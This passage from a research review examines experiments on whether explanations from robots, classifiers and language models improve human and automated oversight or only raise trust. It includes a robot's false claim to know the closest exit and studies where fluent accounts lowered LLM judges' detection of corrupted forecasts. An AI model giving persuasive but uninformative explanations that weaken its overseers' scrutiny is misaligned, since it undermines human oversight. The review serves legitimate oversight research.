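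An obvious follow-up would be to switch off the haptic model, leave the symbolic panel running and ask people to supervise the robot. The panel would still display an orderly plan, but the robot would open fewer bottles. If trust stayed high, people would be extending the credit that the planner had earned to a system that had lost half of what made it work. The follow-up should also last longer than two videos, since the effect of the explanation in Rosenthal and Carter's experiment soon wore off. (Researchers have since run removal tests of this kind on the reasoning that language models display.)

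### Polite and rude automation

Participants in the bottle study only watched. Experiments in which people act on a machine's advice can also show whether a trust-building feature helps the person and the machine as a team. The best-known experiment on machines' manners found that they did more than win trust, though they might seem to be a feature that does only that.

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, put 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid helped them diagnose engine faults. The aid gave correct advice on either six or eight faults out of ten. The polite version gave five seconds' warning before offering advice, gave none if the person was already making the check it was about to recommend, and waited for them to finish before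 moving on. The rude version interrupted without warning and urged the next check before the current one was finished.

People trusted the aid more, and diagnosed a larger share of faults correctly, when it was more reliable and also when it was polite. They did almost as well with the polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with the rude aid that was right 80% of the time. Politeness did not make the aid's advice more accurate, so a test of the aid alone would have found no benefit. Even so, people who preferred the polite aid were preferring the more useful one. The team did better with it, probably because advice that arrives in the middle of a check is distracting.

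To test whether any interruption would have done the same harm, Parasuraman and Miller gave four more people general reminders, some intrusive and some not. They found no significant effect on diagnosis or trust, but they call the whole experiment preliminary, and four people are far too few to rule out an effect.

A larger test did not repeat the result. In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021), 208 students dispatched taxis or chose battlefield targets online with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. They performed better with the rude aid in some conditions, and etiquette affected performance only when the aid recommended decisions, not when it merely organised information. Guyton reports higher trust in the polite aid on some questions, but one of them measured how confident students were of managing without the aid, which is not trust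 in the aid.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), the published account of this work, emphasizes that people relied more on the rude aid. This improved their performance when the aid recommended decisions and was right 80% of the time, but they also reported a heavier workload and less self-confidence. Rudeness plausibly lowered their threshold for accepting advice, which helps when the advice is usually right. Evidently, an interface that people dislike can increase reliance, as a pleasant one can.

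### Following a robot that has got lost

The reverse can also happen, when a system's competence changes but its overseer's behaviour doesn't. In the best-known example, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then simulated a fire by filling the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked one they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it get lost.

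The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot after seeing it fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In further trials, some people followed it even after an experimenter told them that it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, over all the trials, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

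These results are striking, but only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot get lost. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18. The volunteers may also have trusted the university not to lead them into danger. The researchers did not vary the robot's label, lights or pointing arms, so the experiment can't show which of these, if any, made people follow the robot.

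In online experiments by some of the same researchers, by contrast, trust and reliance both followed the robot's competence. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to escape from a virtual maze under time pressure, choosing whether to use a guide robot, and then to choose again for another maze. An efficient robot found the exit within 30 seconds, while a poor one took a roundabout route or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and it correlated strongly with people's decisions to use the robot (0.745). People at a computer had time to think and little to fear, which may be why they were less forgiving than the people facing real smoke.

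Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, varied what a robot told people. Participants in a simulated office followed the robot along a needlessly roundabout route to a meeting room. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. About 12% of people followed the robot when it gave no message, and 22% did when it simply invited them to follow. The figure was 25% when the invitation added "because I am a robot", 32% when it added "because I am an emergency robot" and 44% when the robot claimed to know the closest exit.

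Both exits were equally distant, so the most effective message advertised an advantage that the robot's route didn't have. It nearly quadrupled the number of followers compared with no message. Following the robot neither harmed nor helped anyone, since either exit would do. In a second experiment, a longer, more detailed explanation won no more followers than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

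The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow the robot. The data do not establish this, as the paper's conclusion partly acknowledges. The fair comparison is between the invitation with "because I am a robot" and the same invitation without a reason, and the difference was about two people out of 60. The group that saw no message came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to it alongside the other groups. Experiments on software have tested such placebo explanations more thoroughly.

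### Explanations that reveal a robot's errors

The guide robot gave the same message whether or not its directions were good, so the message couldn't help anyone decide when to follow them. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations that changed with the evidence. Its experiment is probably the best evidence from robotics against the idea that explanations mainly persuade people to trust a system.

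In an online simulation, a robot scouted buildings in a foreign town and told its human partner whether each was safe. The partner chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the town. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of its assessments was wrong. Each version gave either no explanation, its level of confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or a report of what each sensor had detected. The analysis covered 140 people, who each completed three missions with one robot.

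With the faulty robot, explanations improved nearly everything.

| Faulty robot's explanation | Trust (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Confidence level | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Sensor report | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

The share of advice that people followed did not change significantly, so the improvement must have come largely from which advice they followed. If the robot was wrong one time in six, the averages imply that people without an explanation accepted about 78% of its right assessments and 57% of its wrong ones, while people given confidence levels accepted about 96% and 28%. Discrimination (d') rises from roughly 0.6 to 2.3, and the acceptance threshold (c) hardly moves, from about −0.5 to −0.6. With sensor reports, d' is about 1.8. The calculation treats each group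 as a single overseer, so the exact values mean little, but the change is far larger than the one in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment.

The explanations worked because they contained clues to the robot's mistakes. When the camera missed a gunman, another sensor sometimes picked up something suspicious. The robot's confidence then fell, and the sensor report showed the conflict. When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to trust or anything else. A fault that affected every sensor in the same way would have left no such clues, and the explanations might have raised trust without helping.

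The trust ratings alone would have misleadingly suggested serious overtrust. People who received confidence levels rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 and the perfect robot's at 6.18, yet they were much better than the unassisted group at catching the faulty robot's errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because the explanations made it more useful to them. The researchers were more worried that people who received only a confidence level felt they understood how the robot made its decisions. The number contained no information about that process and could not have shown them that the camera was broken.

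### How much a robot's performance counts

People's trust in a robot is also related to how well it works. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 11 papers about trust in robots. Robinette and colleagues report that, of the influences measured, the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. Some of the rest comes from measurement error and from differences between people and situations, so not all of it can be attributed to the robot's displays and manners.

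Recent experiments still find that performance matters, but more for some kinds of trust than others. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel (2025) had 30 students solve visual puzzles beside a simple robot resembling a desk lamp, which pressed buttons to indicate its own answers. Seven of the ten students whose robot was always right would trust its suggestion on a difficult task, compared with one of the ten whose robot was mostly wrong. But competence did not win the robot what the researchers call affective trust, since only one of the 30 students felt that the robot would be there for them when they needed support.

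Influence in the other direction seems easier. Manor and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a similar lamp-like robot made attentive gestures. People felt closer to it and rated it as more capable. Some said its attentiveness implied that it could help with complex tasks. A belief about competence that rests on gestures alone is a clear example of a dissociation, because attentiveness is not evidence of any other skill.

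Explanations don't reliably increase trust. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025), a humanoid robot approached 20 people and crossed a line marking their personal space. Sometimes it explained why it needed to come closer, and sometimes it asked permission first. Asking permission increased trust, but explaining made no significant difference. An experiment with 20 participants could easily have missed a modest effect, though the result fits with the failure of the text summary in the bottle study.

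An explanation can even reduce trust if people find it hard to believe. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 292 people to imagine that a person or a robot offered them a cookie, in some versions with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. People found this much less plausible from a robot, and the less plausible they found it, the less they trusted whoever made the offer and the less willing they were to take the cookie. The researchers measured plausibility but did not vary it directly, so part of the pattern may arise because some people are more suspicious in general. Plausibility is also a poor guide to truth. The robot might have earned more trust by saying the cookies were left over from an office party, even if that was equally false.

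## User studies of explanations for classifiers and decision aids

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as genuine and fake reviews. Classifiers are convenient for experiments on trust because a researcher can change the explanations while keeping the program's answers the same. A participant can also work through fifty recommendations, some of them wrong, in a quarter of an hour, so researchers can see whether an explanation helped people tell good advice from bad.

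### Explanations with no content

If explanations win people over simply by being there, an empty one should work as well as a real one. This idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier to let the experimenter go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. Psychologists call such empty reasons placebic, by analogy with placebo pills.

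Popular accounts usually leave out the half of the experiment in which the experimenter had more pages to copy than the person at the machine. There, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while the real one raised agreement to 42%. The groups were also tiny. Andrew Gelman's blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) puts the effect of the empty reason on small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result, though it used somewhat different wording. Its participants agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason given.

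In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations increase trust in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations and one saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". Both groups that saw explanations gave higher trust ratings than the group that saw none. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four out of ten did in each of the other groups.

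The difference between none and four out of ten has a P value of about 0.09, and Eiband and colleagues sensibly only describe their data. A bigger problem is that the empty explanations weren't quite empty. One of them promised people the best result with the recommended meal, and all four who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. The real explanations also did somewhat better on one question. Six of the ten people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten who saw the empty ones.

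A larger experiment separates what people learn from what they like. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the best answer after each practice question. One group also read a real explanation (a person with a long lifespan should file later, to get higher monthly payments), and another read a restatement of the answer (filing at 70 pays this person the most in the long run). Everyone then took a test without help.

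| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Real | 2.52 |

People who had read real explanations made smaller errors than people who had read empty ones (P = 0.0025), but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the program that explained things to them. A developer who surveyed users would have seen no reason to prefer the explanations that taught them something. This is a dissociation of an unusual kind, in which the useful feature failed to earn extra credit. It also counts against the idea that any explanation pleases people, because the group with empty explanations was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group with none. (The survey asked about satisfaction, which isn't the same thing as trust.)

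Other results are just as mixed. Shymanski and colleagues describe one experiment in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. The copier experiment is therefore a poor guide to software, because people sometimes accept an empty reason, but a reason that looks wrong can make them trust a good system less than they should.

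Automated overseers may be easier to reassure. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judge a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges always saw the data behind each forecast, and sometimes also a fluent written account of it. In one test, some of the accounts described a different week. The judges were no more accurate with a matching account than with a mismatched one or none. Their confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without an account to 3.95 with a matching one and 3.90 with a mismatched one, although the increase with mismatched accounts was only borderline significant. The two models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

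In another test, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs so that the forecasts no longer reflected real consumption. The judges caught 30% of the corrupted forecasts without a written account and 15% with one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the accounts reduced the judges' ability to flag bad forecasts. But the judges also approved more of the sound forecasts, 98.3% with an account and 95.0% without. If all the judgements are pooled as though one overseer had made them, discrimination (d') hardly changes, at about 1.1 in both cases, while the acceptance threshold (c) falls from −1.1 to −1.6. The theory predicts this pattern for a feature that accompanies wrong answers as easily as right ones.

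### Real explanations on right and wrong advice

In the 2010s, many experiments found that people made more accurate decisions when a classifier explained itself. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), re-examined eight of these studies and found that in each one the AI would have done better without the person. In a study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than the people it advises, explanations may improve their decisions only by making them more willing to agree with it.

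To remove this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some people decided whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the exam questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone with an AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the exam questions.

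With confidence scores but no explanations, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people. Adding explanations didn't improve their joint accuracy in any of the tasks. On beer reviews, the published averages rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point from highlighting the words behind the AI's answer.

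The averages conceal two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as we would expect if the explanation mostly made them more likely to agree. On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did about five points better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews obvious and learned to be wary of it. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

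They also tried explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, the display also highlighted the evidence for the other answer. People then agreed less with the uncertain recommendations, as the designers intended, but were no more accurate overall. After rejecting the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one themselves.

Another kind of explanation shows people the whole model instead of giving reasons for each answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula's workings and others saw only its estimates. Those who saw the workings of a short formula were better at predicting its estimates for new apartments. But they followed its estimates no more closely than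 the others did, and they were worse at spotting its large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that people had too much information to take in. If so, an explanation can weaken oversight without increasing trust. In the comparison Bansal and colleagues drew from this work, the average error was $200,000 for the formula alone, $331,000 for people alone and $232,000 for the two together.

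Most participants in these studies were online workers with little at stake. Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) instead tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, sometimes with an AI's assessment and sometimes with a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased; one overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

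| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat map | −9.1 points |

Biased advice did serious harm, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce it, even though they highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis. The trial shows that an explanation can expose a fault and still fail as a safeguard, because the people looking at it don't recognise the fault. It doesn't show that the heat maps misled anyone, although it is often described that way. Accuracy with the biased models was 2.3 points higher with a heat map than without, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher.

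Explanations worked better in Wang and colleagues' experiment with the faulty robot. The person working with the robot could act on a low confidence level without any expertise, whereas a clinician has to know what a heat map for pneumonia should look like.

### When preference and performance diverge

Developers often choose between explanations by asking people which one they like. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this practice by having people judge the nutritional content of meals with an AI's help. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided. Bansal and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that people may prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another. Researchers also commonly test an explanation by asking people to guess what the AI will answer, and this shortcut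 was misleading too.

Bansal and colleagues saw the same thing. An expert picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, as an upper limit on how good the highlighting could be. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the expert's highlights useful, against 38% for the AI's. On book reviews, it was 50% against 40%. Neither group made significantly more accurate decisions. The researchers did not plan these comparisons of ratings in advance, so the sizes of the differences are rough, but nothing suggests that the better-liked explanations worked better.

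People seem especially inclined to trust numbers. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues showed people robots that explained their actions in different ways, one of which was to display the raw numbers behind each choice. People with and without a background in AI both placed what the researchers call unwarranted faith in the numbers, so expertise in AI is not much protection. The two groups had different reasons. Some people who couldn't interpret the numbers at all took them as a sign of intelligence, while people with technical training tended to assume that the numbers could help diagnose a fault, whether or not they could use them that way.

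People also misjudge how much an explanation has taught them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed non-technical users explanations of individual decisions and found that the users felt they understood the system less well after being tested on it. Feeling better informed doesn't always increase trust, either. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people found a system more predictable when explanations highlighted the influential parts of an input than when they used bar charts, but trusted it less than with bar charts or no explanation. This result also doesn't fit the idea that explanations reliably win trust. Perhaps people could now see what the system relied on and didn't like it.

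The clearest recent claim that an explanation raised trust without improving judgement comes from policing. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked people to decide where to send patrols, with advice from a simulated AI. In each of eight rounds, participants picked a location on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The AI was right in four rounds. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw one in text, pictures or both. Among 12 retired Dutch police officers, those who received the combined format rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 41 for the others, but they didn't make better decisions.

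But 12 officers spread over four groups leaves about three in each. Mehrotra and colleagues ran no significance test on this difference, and it could easily reflect who happened to be in which group. In a second study with 180 members of the public, the format had no detectable effect on trust (P = 0.48). What it did change was how useful people found the explanations, with pictures and the combined format rated above no explanation. None of the formats improved any of the four measures of appropriate trust in either study. The failure to help is therefore much better established than the rise in trust. (The researchers also had to decide for themselves which location counted as correct, since nobody can know where crimes would have happened.)

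One officer in the study, whose remark gave the paper its title, thought the system was fundamentally biased, so no explanation of its reasoning could make him trust it. Ratings like his would lower the average trust score. A designer might read that as a failure of the explanation, but the low ratings could equally reflect good judgement.

### What it costs to check

Some explanations do help people catch errors, and the most convincing account of why has to do with effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the assumption that people decide, more or less sensibly, whether checking the AI is worth the trouble. Suppose an overseer believes that the advice is wrong with probability e, and that catching an error is worth L. Checking takes effort k. It is worth doing when

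$$k < e \times L.$$

Suppose a loan officer thinks that one recommendation in five is wrong, and would spend ten minutes to avoid a bad loan. Checking a recommendation is then worthwhile if it takes less than two minutes. If it takes three, the officer will rationally accept every recommendation unchecked. An explanation that cuts the checking time to one minute makes checking worthwhile. But an explanation might instead leave checking as slow as before and persuade the officer that only one recommendation in twenty is wrong. Checking would then be worthwhile only if it took under 30 seconds. Two explanations that look similar on the screen may therefore have opposite effects on how closely the officer scrutinizes recommendations.

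Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Checking a route drawn through a large maze is faster than solving the maze, because a wrong route runs into a wall. Explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong answers when the mazes were easy, but in hard mazes, people who saw a helpful explanation accepted fewer of them. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right, as the inequality predicts.

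This is a serious reply to the view that explanations mainly persuade. It implies that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make the answer easier to check. To find out whether highlighted words give a fair picture of a beer review, a person has to read the review, and by then they know the answer anyway. Fok and Weld argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations merely describe how the AI got there. Even a perfectly faithful account of a model's reasoning may not help a person verify its answer.

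Participants' own accounts support this. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 descriptions of how participants had used the AI. Only 17 mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlighting to read faster. Mentions of checking were rarest on the law school questions, where checking an argument means working through the logic. In the policing study, 12 members of the public said they went with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow, because working out whether it was right was too much work. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also treats it as established that explanations can increase reliance without improving joint performance, and that their value depends on the effort involved.

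This reply is limited because a maze is close to an ideal case, where anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Few of the decisions on which banks and hospitals want AI advice have answers that a person can verify in seconds, and nobody can check a patient's prognosis that way. The theory explains when explanations should work, but not how often real tasks meet that condition.

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) appears to show a large benefit from explanations. It studied Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings for a machine in few trials. In the experiment, 213 people tried to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg with an imaginary cooker that had six settings, starting from the values the program recommended. They had five attempts at each egg. Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three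 with them, shown as a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence or two of text.

Task success rose along with trust. People got 29% of their eggs right without explanations and 54% with them, while average trust scores rose from 58.6 to 61.2. Success rose by nearly one standard deviation across participants and trust by about a quarter of one, so the explanations did not raise trust more than the improvement in success justified. The three formats did not differ significantly on either measure.

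But the explanations contained a large part of the answer. For an ostrich egg, the program recommended a yolk temperature of 63°C, and the correct setting was 62. The explanation included instructions to change that setting to between 61 and 62 and to leave certain others alone. These instructions improve on the original advice more than they justify it. They belong with the working components, since removing them makes the task much harder. They may also be why format didn't matter, because a range of values is equally useful in a sentence or a list.

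Practice may also explain part of the improvement. People always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so they had already cooked three, plus a training egg, before they saw an explanation. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to prevent learning, but they had no group that cooked all six without help. They also report no sign of over-reliance, but this experiment could hardly have detected it, because the explanations were always true and even someone who followed them blindly would have been right to do so.

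The egg study shows that trust and performance can rise together when an explanation carries useful information. Studies of dissociation between the two tend to overlook this ordinary case. We can't tell from the egg study what people would do with a confident sentence that named the wrong range.

### What the pooled averages hide

There are many small experiments on explanations, and their results conflict. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments in which people made decisions with an AI that explained itself. People did better with such an AI than on their own, but the explanations had no detectable effect on performance compared with an AI that gave only its answers.

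In the largest synthesis so far, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments and found a similar result. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. They fell short of the better one mainly on tasks that involved making a decision. They tended to outperform it when people alone were better than the AI, perhaps because such people also know when to overrule the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

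*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Together, these results look like the simplest form of the dissociation, in which explanations raise trust a little but do not improve performance.

That reading is premature, because the meta-analyses cover different experiments and an average effect of zero on performance can arise in several ways. Suppose an explanation makes people five points more accurate when the AI is right and five points less accurate when it is wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, as in the review tasks, the explanation will seem to raise accuracy by 3.4 points. If it is right half the time, as in the policing study, the explanation will seem to do nothing. Researchers choose how often their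 AI is wrong, so the average effect of an explanation partly depends on their choices. Readers can't tell from a pooled figure whether an explanation has no effect on anybody or, like this one, only makes people more willing to accept the AI's answers.

The average also combines tasks as different as mazes and beer reviews. If the account based on the effort of checking is right, explanations have no single effect to estimate, because their benefit depends on whether people can use them to verify an answer. Hardly any experiments measured how long verification took, so a meta-analyst can't sort them by it. The word "explanation" also covers too many different things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an experiment by Silva and colleagues that compared several kinds of explanation in 286 people, attributes many of the field's contradictory conclusions to its lack of consistent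 definitions and evaluation methods.

A positive correlation between explanations and trust is also hard to interpret. The results behind it include people who trusted a faulty robot more because its warnings had kept them alive, and people who trusted a diet app because it mentioned an algorithm. To separate these cases, each experiment would have to report sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) with and without the explanation, but many published studies report only overall accuracy and a trust score.

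## Experiments in which people judge language-model answers

A language model's explanations are written in the same fluent prose as its answers, whereas a classifier's explanation usually looks like a chart or some highlighting. Many language models also show users a reasoning trace, or a summary of it, which reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such text affects people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants knew enough to follow an argument about these problems but not enough to solve them. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct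 judgement.

All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. A second group also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of those traces. The fourth group read explanations of why each answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against each answer. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and arguments afterwards, using only the problem and the answer.

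| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

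The acceptance rates are from the paper. The last two columns are this report's calculations from those rates, using the formulas for d' and c as if each group were a single overseer.

### Did the traces only persuade?

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answers, and no more of the wrong ones. The paper describes both traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", because they supposedly make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but its figures for traces don't fit that description. People who saw traces were readier to accept answers in general, but they were also better at telling right from wrong. If the traces had lowered people's threshold for accepting answers by the same amount without helping them tell right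 from wrong, they would have accepted about 62% of the wrong answers instead of 54%.

The description fits the one-sided explanations better, since they were the only text that increased acceptance of wrong answers. But they increased acceptance of right answers by more.

Palod and colleagues also state that only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the summaries did both too, to a lesser degree. Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. They attribute the higher figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without help. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the texts shown to the other groups did help.

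These results don't prove that traces are useful. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the estimates are imprecise. Discrimination was higher with traces than with bare answers (P ≈ 0.11), and the threshold was lower (P ≈ 0.12). Half of the problems were also the same for everybody, so two wrong answers account for half of the judgements of wrong answers. If the trace for one of those two answers happened to look shaky, it could have produced much of the result.

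People's own knowledge may matter as well. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly, against 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with arguments on both sides. But when they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of bare answers correctly, against 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with both sides. Perhaps the extra text led some of them to abandon a correct opinion. Few people claimed to know an answer, though, so these percentages are very rough.

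### Which explanations people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The highest-rated explanations came from a model that had no part in producing the answers and no information about how R1 reached them. R1 did write the traces itself, before giving its answers, but finding out whether a trace produces the answer requires tests on the model itself.

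Part of the reason is probably that raw traces are hard to read. In *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

Palod and colleagues report enough percentages to reconstruct how acceptance varied with these ratings. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. People therefore accepted most answers, right or wrong, when they found the trace helpful, and their discrimination between right and wrong answers was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 for the unhelpful traces.

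This is the study's best support for the view that traces persuade, but the difference in discrimination could still be chance. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so those who had decided that an answer was wrong may have rated its trace as less helpful. The pattern was reversed for the two-sided arguments. People judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they didn't.

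An older experiment, *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-3.5 read a passage and write a rationale, then answer a question from the rationale alone, so the rationale was a working part of the system by design. The experiment compared people's trust in five rationale formats with the accuracy of the resulting answers. For general reading questions, people most trusted step-by-step procedures and annotated reports, which quote the passage and draw an inference from each quotation. The system was right 66.1% of the time with procedures and 60.3% with annotated reports, but it did best with decision trees, at 68.6%. For questions about medical research, annotated reports were among the most trusted formats and also led to the most accurate answers, at 70.2%, compared with 46.7% for decision trees.

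Trust and performance matched in one task and only partly matched in the other. Malaviya and colleagues collected trust ratings only for correct answers, so their results don't show whether any format would have helped people notice a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models.

### Longer explanations

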